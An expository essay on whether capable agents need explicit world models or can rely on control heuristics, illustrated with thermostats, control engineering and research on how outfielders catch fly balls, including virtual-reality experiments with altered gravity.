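# Do Capable Agents Need Explicit World Models, or Can Control Heuristics Suffice?

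## What counts as a world model, and what counts as a control heuristic

A baseball outfielder chasing a fly ball has to reach the place where it will land at about the same time as the ball. Psychologists have two main explanations of how fielders do this. In one, the fielder estimates the ball's flight, works out where it will land and runs there. This requires a world model, meaning anything that can be used to predict what is likely to follow from a given state and action. In the other, the fielder watches the ball and keeps adjusting pace so that a visual angle follows a certain pattern, which brings the fielder to the ball without working out a landing point. This is a control heuristic, a rule that turns current sensory quantities directly into action without predicting future states.

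AI researchers ask the same question about artificial agents, systems that observe an environment and act on it over many steps. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether flexible, goal-directed behaviour requires a world model or whether an agent can learn to act without one. Engineers care because accurate models of messy real environments are very hard to learn, and an agent that relies on a model is limited by how good that model is. For safety researchers, access to an agent's model would help them predict what the agent will do and check its plans beforehand. They also worry about mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for outputs scoring high on an objective represented inside them. A system that searches through possible futures needs some way to predict them, while one that runs on heuristics may never compare futures.

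### States, actions and delays

Home heating can illustrate all the terms. A thermostat reads the air temperature in a room and switches the boiler on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A more elaborate controller downloads the weather forecast and simulates how the house would warm and cool until tomorrow night under several hundred boiler schedules. It scores each schedule for comfort and fuel use, then starts following the best one. Ten minutes later, it takes new readings and repeats the process.

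The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, here the air and wall temperatures and the weather outside. An agent usually observes only part of it. An action is anything the agent can do, such as firing the boiler. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) describe how the environment behaves. Each is the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities whose error stays below a stated bound.

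A policy maps what an agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. Both heating controllers have policies, since the term applies whether an agent chooses its actions with a two-line rule or a long simulation.

Both controllers also rely on feedback. Their actions change what they sense next, and the new readings change their next action. Feedback works well as long as latency, the delay between a change in the world and the response to it, is short. In a house with heated concrete floors, the thermostat will keep the boiler burning until the air reaches 21 degrees, and by then the floor may hold enough heat to push the room to 24. Fast arm movements have the same problem, because a visual correction takes 150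 to 250 milliseconds and a very fast reach lasts only 150.

One remedy for delayed sensory feedback is a forward model. *Forward models for physiological motor control* (Miall and Wolpert, 1996) defines it as a representation that uses the current state of the motor system and the motor command to predict the next state. A brain with a forward model can act on the predicted result of a command before sensory feedback arrives.

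In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Model-based methods choose actions by consulting a predictive model, while model-free methods learn or apply a policy without one. Model-free methods can still produce far-sighted behavior. For example, a program can learn to set traps several moves deep in tic-tac-toe by playing many games and adjusting its estimate of its chance of winning from each position. It does this without modeling its opponent or searching through sequences of moves.

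### Three things "it has a world model" can mean

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) separates explicit world models, which an agent can run forward to imagine futures, from implicit ones, which capture predictive regularities without a standalone function for the dynamics. Zhu uses the term more broadly still, remarking that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is much stricter. It requires an internal model of hidden state, of how observations arise from that state, and of how actions change it, and it excludes systems that only predict pixels or words. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether it has a world model, so it helps to split the claim that an agent has one into several narrower claims.

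Suppose a family wants the house at 20 degrees by seven every morning. Their controller uses a table that lists a boiler start time for each combination of indoor and outdoor temperature. An installer filled in the table by trial and error over several winters, moving an entry earlier if the house was still cold at seven and later if it had warmed up too soon. The controller never predicts a temperature. But anyone who knows that the house reaches 20 degrees just by seven can work out from the table how fast it warms. If the boiler starts at five on a mild night with the rooms at 16 degrees, the house gains four degrees in two hours. If the entry for a hard frost at the same indoor temperature is four o'clock, the same gain takes three hours.

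The family's controller therefore has a recoverable model, meaning facts about how the environment behaves that someone can work out from the agent's choices, whether or not any part of the agent stores them as such. To infer these facts from the table, a reader must assume the table is a good one, because a badly filled table would give a false picture of the house. A reader could learn almost nothing about a building from an ordinary thermostat, since it switches at 19 and 21 degrees in both a stone barn and a greenhouse.

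The recent theorems about general agents concern models in this recoverable sense. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that a model is encoded in the agent's policy but leaves open whether the agent uses it for planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their result and likewise estimates the environment from the agent's actions.

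A represented model is information about the environment that a researcher can read from the agent's internal activity and that changes the agent's behaviour when altered. Suppose a small neural network that receives the last day's readings replaces the family's table. The house has no sensor in its walls, but an engineer finds units in the network whose activity tracks the temperature of the brickwork. When the engineer sets those units to the values that go with cold walls, the boiler starts earlier. Both steps are needed, because activity that correlates with wall temperature might not affect when the boiler starts.

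Even then, the engineer has found only a representation of the walls' current temperature, and has not yet shown that the network represents how that temperature will change. Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for predictive models, which they distinguish from the representations of the current state that other work calls world models. When a study reports a represented model, one should therefore ask whether the researchers found only a description of the present or also a way to predict the future from it.

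An explicit world model is a distinct part of an agent that predicts future states and that the agent consults when choosing an action. The controller with the weather forecast has one, and it also performs search by generating candidate schedules, scoring them and choosing the best. The family's table has a recoverable model, but it has no separate part that makes predictions and it performs no search.

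Conversely, a controller might contain an excellent simulator but a faulty planner, and choose so badly that nobody could reconstruct the house from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can learn a good model and still fail their standard of competence through errors in planning, and that the model may then be recoverable from its internal activity but not from its choices.

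### When the model stays with the designer

A controller can also be designed entirely from a model yet contain no model itself. One example is the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering that Zhu describes. The engineer starts with known dynamics, s′ = As + Ba + w, where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise. The aim is to minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. A backward calculation called the Riccati recursion yields the best policy, which is a simple multiplication, a = −Ks.

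In a made-up example, s is the number of degrees a room is above target, and a is the heating above the level that would hold it steady there. With a at zero, a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size each hour, and one unit of extra heat adds half a degree. If the engineer weighs squared degrees and squared units of heat equally, the recursion settles at a K of about 0.62, so a room two degrees too cold gets roughly 1.25 extra units. The engineer needed a model to find K, but the device on the wall can use it without one. In a leakier house, where deviations shrink to 0.8 of their size each hour, the best K is about 0.50, but the device will keep multiplying by 0.62 until somebody changes it.

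No one can work out the room's insulation and heater strength from 0.62 alone, because many combinations of the two lead to the same figure. But an engineer could solve for both given the best values of K for several different weightings of comfort against fuel. A controller that serves more goals well reveals more about its environment through its choices.

Zhu compares this regulator with model predictive control, in which the controller itself solves a planning problem over a limited horizon, carries out only the first action, and then solves the problem again with updated information. The weather-simulating heater works this way. In machine learning, a policy can be more like the regulator. Researchers can train it on simulated experience from a learned world model and then run it without that model, so "model-based" may describe how an agent learned but not how it acts.

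### Two traditions

The best-known case against models is Rodney Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" (1991). Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, held that "the world is its own best model" because a robot that can look again has little need for an internal copy. On this view, intelligent behaviour comes from continuous loops between perception and action. Brooks was criticising the explicit models that designers of the time put at the centre of their robots. His criticism would still apply even if an observer could recover facts about a room from a robot's movements.

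Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, describe robots that show how far this approach can go. Maris and te Boekhorst built small robots with a single rule, to turn away from any obstacle they detected, and then switched off the front sensor. A robot that met a white block head-on did not detect it and pushed it until something at the side made the robot turn and leave the block behind. When several robots ran at once, the scattered blocks ended up in heaps. The robots appeared to be tidying, though nothing in them specified a tidy floor. Wilson and Golonka draw the strong conclusion from such cases that bodies and their perceptual links to the world can replace internal simulation, and they apply it to the outfielder. The robots show only that behaviour can look planned when it is not, and it would take experiments on people to establish whether they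 catch balls that way.

Psychologists who study heuristics in human judgement reach a similar position. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore information, and describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of such rules, each suited to certain environments. They object to Richard Dawkins's remark that a fielder "behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations", arguing that a fielder who attends to one angle can ignore wind, spin, air resistance and the ball's initial speed.

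Their broader claim is that ignoring information can improve accuracy as well as save effort. One of their rules, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It goes through the cues from most to least reliable and stops at the first that distinguishes the two. Across 20 data sets, the rule used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, and predicted new cases more accurately. Regression fitted the known cases better, but partly by fitting chance patterns in them. This is good evidence that more calculation doesn't always help. It is weaker evidence about control, because take-the-best produces judgements rather than movements, and none of the data sets required anyone to act in time.

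Motor control researchers turned to internal models to explain how people cope with delayed sensory feedback. When people lift an object between finger and thumb, their grip tightens in step with the load and stays just above the force needed to prevent slipping. If they waited to feel a slip, they would tighten their grip too late, so the usual explanation is that a forward model predicts the load from the commands sent to the arm. Researchers also describe inverse models, which calculate the command that will produce a desired movement. An inverse model is closer to a policy than to a world model, and evidence for an inverse model need not be evidence for a world model. For example, people who practise reaching while a robot arm pushes their hand aside learn to move straight, and veer the opposite way when the push stops. They have clearly adjusted their commands, but they could have done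 so without predicting anything.

This tradition still has opponents. In *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, Mangalam (2025) argues that researchers switch between three meanings of "internal model": a metaphor, a literal mechanism in the brain, and a mathematical device for fitting data. Mangalam also argues that, with enough free parameters, researchers can describe almost any behaviour as the work of an internal model. This objection is strong when behaviour is the only evidence, but weaker for claims about artificial networks, because researchers can read a network's activity, alter it and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

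Model-based reinforcement learning has a more practical motive. In Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, an agent learns a model from real experience and uses it to plan while it continues to act. According to Oh, the main attraction is that a model of how the environment responds to actions is separate from any particular goal, so an agent can keep the model when its task changes. The agent can also rehearse actions in simulation that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to try for real.

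### What "capable" means

Whether a capable agent needs a world model depends on what it has to do. A thermostat's one task is to control temperature, and in a suitable house it does this very reliably without containing a model.

Robustness to change is a different requirement, and agents with a model do not always meet it better than agents without one. If someone opens a window, the thermostat responds to the cold air, whatever the cause. A simulator fitted to the house before the owners built an extension will misjudge every schedule until somebody refits it. Feedback handles many such disturbances, though it would not solve the thermostat's problem with the slow concrete floor. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that agents need a causal model, one that captures which variables influence which, to adapt to a sufficiently large range of altered environments. Richens and colleagues add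 that such adaptation takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment.

In the theorem, "capable" means able to pursue many goals. A family might want the heating system to have the house warm by seven, to spend no more than five pounds by Friday, or to dry the laundry before the guests arrive and then let the rooms cool. The thermostat cannot accept such instructions. The family's table would need new entries for each one, whereas the simulating controller needs only a new way of scoring schedules.

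An outfielder catching a fly ball has one goal and can watch the ball for most of its flight, but the ball's speed and direction and the wind vary from hit to hit. Catching is therefore a demanding test of a rule's reliability and of some kinds of robustness. A rule that passes this test may still be useless to an agent with many different goals.

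## Catching a fly ball by watching an angle

In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays of the New York Giants looked up at a long drive to centre field, turned his back on it, ran to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. In 1995 Chodosh, Lifson and Tabin argued in *Science* that skilled outfielders generally work this way, watching the start of the flight, predicting where the ball will come down, then running there as fast as they can and waiting. Psychologists call this trajectory prediction, and Wilson and Golonka treat it as the standard explanation. Air resistance and spin keep a real ball from following a simple parabola, so a fielder who predicts from the first part of the flight would need a sophisticated internal model, as Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014) point out in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*.

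In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found that a fielder could reach the spot where a fly ball will land without a model of its flight, by running so that a single visual quantity changes steadily.

### Chapman's derivation

Suppose a batter hits a ball straight at a fielder, and ignore air resistance, spin and the fielder's height. The ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed v_x and vertical speed v_y. After t seconds its height is

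y = v_y t − ½ g t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The ball returns to the ground at time T = 2v_y / g. Replacing v_y with gT/2 puts the height in a more convenient form:

y = ½ g t (T − t)

Now put the fielder at the landing point. The ball has T − t seconds left to fly, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is v_x (T − t). The elevation angle α is the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance:

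tan α = ½ g t (T − t) / [v_x (T − t)] = g t / (2 v_x)

The time remaining cancels out, and the tangent rises at the constant rate g / (2v_x) for the whole flight.

The tangent of α also rises at a constant rate for a fielder who starts too deep and runs in at a constant speed u, arriving with the ball. At time t this fielder still has u(T − t) to run, so the horizontal gap between fielder and ball is (v_x + u)(T − t). The time remaining cancels again, leaving tan α = g t / [2(v_x + u)]. The rate depends on u, which is negative for a fielder who starts too shallow and runs back.

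The argument also works in reverse, which makes it useful to a fielder. Suppose a fielder who knows none of these quantities runs so that the tangent rises at a constant rate c. The horizontal gap must equal the height divided by ct, or g(T − t) / (2c). The gap therefore closes at time T, when the ball lands. This is true for any positive c, so the fielder doesn't need to know the right rate beforehand and can hold the rate seen at the start.

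For example, a ball with v_x and v_y both equal to 20 m/s stays up for about 4.08 seconds and lands about 81.5 metres away. The table gives the tangent of the elevation angle for three fielders who stand still.

| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.245 | 0.491 | 0.736 |
| 10 m too deep | 0.211 | 0.395 | 0.503 |
| 10 m too shallow | 0.293 | 0.646 | 1.373 |

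For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent rises by about 0.245 every second. For the fielder who is too deep, the gain falls from 0.211 in the first second to about 0.11 in the third. For the one who is too shallow, it grows from 0.293 to 0.727 over the same period, because the ball is about to pass overhead. So a fielder who sees the rise slowing down should run in, and one who sees it speeding up should run back. In this example, either fielder can reach the landing point in time by running the ten metres at a steady 2.45 m/s, which also makes the tangent rise evenly.

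The tangent corresponds to the height of the ball's image on a flat vertical screen that stays a fixed distance in front of the eye. Keeping the tangent's rate of rise constant keeps the image's acceleration at zero, so researchers call the strategy optical acceleration cancellation (OAC).

McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards for balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of the ball's elevation angle at zero, which took them through the catching place just as the ball arrived.

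Real fielders hesitate before they start and rarely run at a constant speed, and real balls do not fly in parabolas. Chapman wrongly believed that air resistance and spin had a negligible effect. But the strategy depends on much less than the derivation suggests. The horizontal gap always equals the ball's height above eye level divided by tan α. If the elevation angle keeps rising without reaching 90 degrees, the gap must shrink to zero as the ball drops to eye level. McLeod and Dienes used this reasoning to show that a fielder need not compute a tangent. Any way of running that lets the angle increase but keeps it below 90 degrees will lead to the ball, provided the fielder is fast enough. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018), in *No free lunch in ball catching*, also proved that Chapman's strategy guarantees interception under disturbances that resemble air resistance.

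### Balls hit to one side

Tresilian showed in 1995 that fielders limited to human running speeds would often fail to reach balls hit to their left or right if they controlled only the elevation angle. To reach these balls, they have to start moving sideways early.

One way to do so is to keep a constant bearing angle (CBA). The bearing is the horizontal direction from the fielder to the ball, measured against a fixed line on the ground. If the ball drifts to the right of its original bearing, the fielder speeds up to the right until the drift stops. While the bearing holds steady and the gap closes, the fielder and the ball are on course to meet. Höfer and colleagues note that bearing is somewhat harder to measure than elevation, because an agent that turns must track its own rotation to preserve the reference line.

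McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006), in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, combined sideways control with Chapman's strategy. In their theory, GOAC, the fielder controls two angles independently. The elevation angle must increase at a decreasing rate, as it does when its tangent rises steadily, and the bearing must change at a constant rate, which may be zero. At each moment, the required elevation puts the fielder on a circle around the point on the ground directly beneath the ball, and the required bearing puts the fielder on a line from that point. The fielder must be where the line meets the circle, and this determines running speed and direction without the fielder choosing either.

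McLeod and colleagues allowed for rates other than zero because of how people ran. In one experiment, five amateur cricketers each took 40 easy catches. Three accelerated until they were level with the ball sideways and then matched its sideways speed, which brought the bearing back to its starting value. The other two got ahead of the ball and slowed down as they neared its line of flight. In a harder experiment, a machine launched tennis balls from almost 15 metres up, leaving the fielders under two seconds. Those who had to run a long way sideways let the bearing change at a fairly steady rate, as much as 21 degrees per second, and reached the ball's line of flight only as they caught it. Strict CBA describes only some of these catches, while GOAC describes them all, though partly because it rules out less.

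The main rival to OAC is the linear optical trajectory theory, or LOT, which McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed in 1995. In LOT, the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel in a straight line. This requires the image's elevation angle to grow in proportion to its horizontal angle, measured from the direction in which the fielder currently sees home plate. The theory was partly a response to a weakness in OAC. The three psychologists wrote that people "appear to lack the ability to discriminate accelerations accurately", in an abstract reproduced in *How baseball outfielders determine where to run to catch fly balls* (ncbi rofl, 2010). A fielder can judge whether the image's path bends without judging how the image's speed changes.

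LOT and GOAC often lead to nearly the same running path. When a fielder following GOAC approaches the ball's line of flight from the side, both of LOT's angles increase, and the image's path may look roughly straight as a by-product. The theories differ most clearly when the ball comes directly at the fielder. There is no horizontal angle, and the image moves in a straight vertical line whether the fielder is about to catch the ball or miss it by twenty metres. LOT therefore gives no guidance on whether to run in or back. It also implies that fielders always reach the ball on the run, whereas outfielders with time to spare sometimes stop and wait. GOAC allows this because a fielder can finish moving sideways early and may already be at the right depth.

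Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) present LOT as an extension of OAC rather than a competitor. The extension covers balls hit straight at the fielder, but the claim that fielders link the two angles on other catches still needs support. McLeod and colleagues tested that claim on 165 successful catches from their harder experiment. They placed simulated fielders where the real ones had been for the first 600 milliseconds of each flight, then moved them in 40-millisecond steps as each theory predicted. The GOAC fielder was on average 19.0 centimetres from the real one, and the LOT fielder 22.4. When the hands began to move towards the ball, the average errors were 24.4 and 34.3 centimetres. GOAC did better even though the simulation favoured LOT by giving its fielder the real fielder's elevation angles throughout. But both theories fit well and the camera measurements were off by about 16 centimetres,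 so a gap of a few centimetres is weak evidence for choosing between them.

### Changing the ball in mid-flight

It is just as hard to rule out trajectory prediction by watching ordinary catches. McLeod and colleagues point out that in the harder experiment the fielders were always still moving when they took the ball, though if they had known where it would land, they would presumably have gone there and waited. The cricketers on the easier task also did not slow down at the end with practice, as they would have if they had been learning the landing spots. They averaged 1.62 m/s just before the catch in their last dozen catches, against 1.45 m/s in the first dozen. However, a fielder who predicts the landing point might also still be running at the end. Höfer and colleagues observe that running there as fast as possible is neither necessary nor helpful, since the fielder only has to arrive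 on time and a gust may move the ball in the meantime.

Postma, den Otter and Zaal had women with experience of ball sports wear mobile eye trackers while a machine fired tennis balls at them from 20 metres. The women watched the ball for 95.5 per cent of the trial when they caught it, and for 92.9 per cent of the time before they called out that they could not reach it. They kept watching even near their top speed, when tracking is presumably difficult, so Mays's catch was unusual. The result fits continuous guidance better than a single early prediction, but the researchers acknowledge that a fielder who predicts could also keep watching.

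Zaal and Michaels (2003) argued that earlier studies had shown only that people can detect the information Chapman's strategy needs and that their running is consistent with the strategy. To show that people use this information, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether their running changes. Virtual reality makes this possible because a simulated ball does not have to obey physics.

Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren published such a test in 2009. According to Brown University, where they did the work, eight varsity baseball and four varsity softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely after virtual balls in a space 40 feet (about 12 metres) square. The computer changed the vertical motion of some balls in mid-flight, so that they followed paths no real ball could. The researchers recorded the positions of the players' heads and gloves.

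The earlier example shows how this can separate the theories. Suppose the ball that starts with horizontal and vertical speeds of 20 m/s flies normally to its highest point, 20.4 metres up, and then drops at a constant 10 m/s. It lands at the same place and time as before. A fielder who worked out the landing point from the first half of the flight, and is already there, should stay put and make the catch. But seen from there, the ball now comes down in a straight line towards the eye, and the tangent, which had been rising steadily, stops at 0.5. A fielder who uses OAC will treat this as a sign that the ball is falling short, run in from the right spot, and have to back up before the ball arrives. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would come in almost seven metres, though no human could change direction fast enough to do that.

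If the ball is also heading to one side, LOT predicts that a purely vertical change will disturb the fielder's sideways running. When the vertical angle stops growing normally, the fielder has to adjust the horizontal angle to match. A fielder who controls the two angles separately can leave the sideways running largely as it was.

The players behaved as OAC predicts. They kept tracking the ball and ran forwards or backwards to cancel its optical acceleration. Fox News reported that they also controlled their forward and backward movement separately from their sideways movement, which is evidence against LOT. *Mystified by the ability to catch a fly ball?* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2010) quoted the researchers' conclusion that catching a ball requires no internal model of its trajectory.

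This is stronger evidence than any number of normal catches, and it counts heavily against the fielder Chodosh, Lifson and Tabin described, who predicts once and then runs. A fielder who keeps revising the prediction is harder to rule out. In the example, when the ball suddenly starts to drop at 10 m/s, a predictor who assumes normal gravity from then on will expect it to land more than 15 metres short, and will run in as the OAC fielder does. When the ball doesn't speed up as expected, the predictor will revise the estimate and back away. The two fielders differ in how far and how quickly they move, so an experimenter would have to compare their whole paths, and the result would depend on which model of flight the predictor is assumed to use.

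### Why infielders stagger under pop-ups

A theory of catching gains support if it also explains the errors people make. Professional infielders sometimes wander back and forth beneath a very high pop-up and lunge for it at the last moment, even though it looks easy to catch. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) proposed that the fielders are following OAC correctly and that the ball's flight misleads them.

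When the bat strikes well below the centre of the ball, the result is a pop-up, which rises steeply with heavy backspin. The spin produces the Magnus force, which acts at right angles to the ball's direction of travel. On an ordinary fly ball this force acts mainly upwards and lengthens the flight. On a pop-up it pushes the ball back towards home plate on the way up and away from it on the way down, so the ball loses horizontal speed as it climbs and regains it as it falls. The path can come to a point at the top, and with enough spin the ball flies a complete loop.

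McBeath and colleagues simulated an 85 mph pitch meeting a bat at 55 mph, varied how far below centre the bat struck, and calculated how a fielder who followed OAC exactly would run. With an offset of 1.6 inches, the ball lands near where the fielder started. The ball slows so much on the way up that the fielder runs in too far, then lurches back in the last second as the ball speeds up outwards. With an offset of 1.5 inches, the ball lands just behind the fielder, who goes back, then forwards, then back again. With an offset of 1.7 inches, the ball loops and lands about 30 feet from home plate. This flight is the wildest of the three, but a fielder starting 100 feet away runs fairly smoothly, with a slight overshoot at the end. In all three cases the fielder's last movement is backwards.

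Former major league players said that this matched their experience and that the hardest pop-ups land 100 to 130 feet from home plate, near the edge of the outfield grass. The explanation is attractive because one rule accounts for both smooth and clumsy catches. But McBeath and colleagues compared their simulated paths with players' reports and familiar scenes from games, and did not measure fielders' paths under real pop-ups. Trajectory prediction could also explain the stagger. A fielder whose internal model came from ordinary fly balls would expect a smooth, nearly parabolic path and would have to keep correcting the estimate. Major league games average almost five pop-ups, and teams practise them a good deal, yet infielders never seem to become as reliable under them as outfielders are under high fly balls. This favours a fixed rule, because a flexible internal model would probably improve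 more with that much practice, unless wind and bright skies limit the players.

### Can people see optical acceleration?

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser's objection remains. If people are bad at judging whether something is accelerating, they can hardly run in a way that cancels its acceleration.

Fielders may not need to judge the angle's acceleration. Höfer and colleagues showed that Chapman's strategy can work from the angle's velocity alone. A fielder could remember roughly how fast the ball was rising at first and notice when it rises faster or slower than that. People may also have better information than experiments with moving dots on a screen suggest. When they follow a ball, their muscles and the balance organs in the inner ear register how fast their eyes and head are turning. Oudejans and colleagues argued that fielders could use these signals as well as the image on the retina.

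Feedback helps too, because the fielder doesn't have to get the answer right at a glance. In the table, the tangent for the fielder who is ten metres too shallow gains only a fifth more in the second second of flight than in the first, but it gains twice as much in the third as in the second, which would be hard to miss. But by then only about a second of flight remains, and the fielder would have to run at more than 9 m/s to get back in time. McLeod and colleagues set the top speed of their simulated fielders at 7 m/s, close to what they had seen in real ones. Poor sensitivity to small changes would therefore matter on long runs, where the fielder has to set off early. Warren suggests that differences in this sensitivity may be one reason some people catch so much better than others.

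### What the fielder may still need to predict

OAC works without an explicit world model. McLeod and Dienes stress that the fielder who follows it does not know where or when the ball will land. Many people who have chased a ball will recognise the feeling that they are going to get there, even though they could not point to the landing place. An observer could also recover little of a model from the fielder's behaviour. The rule includes neither gravity nor air resistance, so even someone who had the complete rule could not work out the strength of gravity from it, just as they could not learn about a house from an ordinary thermostat.

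These experiments do not rule out that fielders have an internal model and sometimes use it. Running to within reach of the ball is only part of catching it. In roughly the last half-second, fielders move their hands to meet the ball, and McLeod and colleagues assume that a different mechanism takes over. Fielders also have to decide whether a ball is worth chasing. That decision concerns the future, and Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that OAC does not account for it. A fielder can cancel optical acceleration for a while and still be too slow to reach the ball.

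Delay is a further difficulty, because the ball has moved by the time a fielder reacts to seeing it, and a runner needs time to change speed. *Catching fly balls* (Kistemaker, Faber and Beek, 2009) pointed out that earlier tests of Chapman's strategy had ignored both this delay and the catcher's own acceleration. A continuous loop can tolerate some delay, but a forward model would compensate for it directly, and would have to include something about how balls fall. A fielder who relied on OAC alone would need no knowledge of gravity, so a change in gravity should not disrupt their catching. *The predictive outfielder* (2025) therefore tested catching under altered gravity.

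## Evidence that fielders also predict

Suppose two balls cover the same ground in the same time, but gravity is 10 per cent stronger for one of them. That ball has to leave with more upward speed to land at the same time, and at every moment it is 10 per cent higher than the other. The tangent of its elevation angle is therefore also 10 per cent larger throughout, so the same running path makes both tangents rise steadily, and a fielder who uses OAC can run the same way for both balls. A fielder who predicts the flight by assuming Earth's gravity will go wrong, because under that gravity a ball rising so fast would stay in the air longer and travel further.

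Borja Aguado and Joan López-Moliner based the experiment in *The predictive outfielder* on this difference. They tested twelve people in virtual reality but excluded one from the analysis because of noisy eye-tracking data. A virtual football flew towards each participant from 40 metres away and descended to eye height three metres from their starting position, in one of ten directions. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker, and the ball's diameter was 22 centimetres, 10 per cent larger or 10 per cent smaller. Flight time varied randomly between 3.15 and 3.85 seconds, independently of gravity.

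The ball vanished for the last 10 per cent of each flight. Participants kept moving towards where they thought it would land, and pressed a button when they judged it had dropped back to eye height. Each participant completed 900 trials without feedback on their accuracy, so they could not use their errors to correct a mistaken assumption about gravity.

### From an angle to a running speed

Aguado and López-Moliner's model of the fielder starts with the time the ball has left in the air:

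T_c = 2sω / (gθ cos α)

Here s is the ball's real diameter and g is the acceleration due to gravity, both of which the fielder has to assume or estimate. The other quantities are visual: α is the elevation angle, ω is the rate at which α is rising, and θ is the angle the ball spans at the eye, with angles in radians.

At launch the ball is at eye height, so cos α is 1 and the formula simplifies. Dividing s by θ gives the ball's distance, and multiplying that by ω gives its upward speed, v. The ball returns to eye height after 2v/g seconds. At 40 metres, for example, a football spans 0.0055 radians. If its elevation angle is rising at 0.43 radians (about 25 degrees) per second, its upward speed is about 17 m/s and it will be back at eye height in 3.5 seconds. The formula is correct at launch wherever the ball is heading, but after that, for a fielder who stands still, it remains exact only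 if the ball will land neither in front of nor behind the fielder.

The fielder then works out where the ball will land. The fielder estimates how fast the ball is approaching from the growth and rise of its image, and multiplies this speed by T_c to get how far it will still travel towards the fielder. If that is less than the ball's present distance from the fielder, it will land in front of the fielder. Multiplying the ball's sideways speed by T_c gives how far to the left or right it will land. The fielder divides the distance to the landing place in each direction by T_c to get the running speed needed in that direction. The simulated fielder waits 350 milliseconds before moving, accelerates towards these speeds, and keeps recalculating them as the view changes.

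The sideways part of this scheme involves less prediction than it seems to. The scheme multiplies the ball's sideways speed by T_c and then divides by T_c, which leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Gravity therefore matters only for running in or back, and the sideways rule is close to keeping a constant bearing.

### How gravity changed the paths

Gravity affected the direction in which people moved (F = 64.42, p < 0.001, where F compares the variation between gravity conditions with the unexplained variation). When gravity was stronger than normal, their paths shifted away from the ball. They came in later for balls landing in front of them and went back sooner for balls landing behind. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite shift for the forward paths, but the paper's other descriptions match the account here, as does *Estimating motion and time-to-contact in 3D environments*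 (Aguado Ramírez, 2022), the doctoral thesis in which the experiment first appeared.

A fielder who predicts where the ball will land would make this error. If they assume Earth's gravity when gravity is really 10 per cent stronger, they will expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds. A ball that is going to land level with them will seem at launch to be heading for a spot four metres behind them. The timing error is always a tenth of the time remaining, so it shrinks as the ball comes down, and a fielder who keeps recalculating can still end up close to the right place.

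Aguado and López-Moliner simulated a fielder who used generalized optical acceleration cancellation, the strategy that the 2009 virtual-reality experiment had favoured. Stronger gravity increases the optical acceleration to be cancelled, so an imperfect fielder will respond a little more strongly, coming in sooner for short balls and going back sooner for long ones. The simulated paths showed this pattern, but people's paths shifted the same way for both short and long balls.

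The predictive model also matched people's speeds slightly better than the heuristic did. It accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in average speed both sideways and in depth, compared with about 94 and 96 per cent for the heuristic. People slowed their sideways movement after about 1.5 seconds, but the heuristic fielder did not. Gravity also had a small effect on people's sideways speed, which the predictive model missed, as expected, because its rule for sideways movement does not include gravity.

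Both models fit well, so the direction of the shift is better evidence than the percentages. The predictive model also had one more free parameter, the weight that the fielder gives to Earth's gravity as opposed to the simulated gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore refitted two and then four of the heuristic's parameters for the altered gravities, but it still did not reproduce the pattern. This partly addresses Mangalam's complaint that an internal model with enough free parameters can fit anything, though it rules out only one kind of heuristic.

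A simpler rule might, for instance, make people hang back whenever a ball rises fast. Balls rise faster under strong gravity, but also when the flight is long. Aguado Ramírez found that flight time had no overall effect on people's paths, which counts against such a rule. However, flight time did affect the paths for some landing directions, so the results do not completely separate the effect of gravity from the effect of how fast the ball rises.

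### How much gravity people assumed

The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of only 0.192 and the simulated gravity a weight of 0.808. When gravity was 10 per cent too strong, people moved as if they thought it was about 8 per cent too strong. In the example above, they would have expected at launch that the ball would land about 70 centimetres too deep, rather than four metres.

This result counts against the idea that people have a fixed internal value for gravity. In *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, Jörges and López-Moliner (2017) argued that a lifetime on Earth makes the expectation of Earth's gravity so reliable that it overrides conflicting sensory evidence. They also reviewed experiments showing that people are very poor at seeing arbitrary accelerations. If both claims were true of running fielders, the weight should have been near one. The 2025 explanation is that people picked up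 the simulated gravity from how the visual quantities in the formula changed. But this means they relied mostly on vision while they could see the ball.

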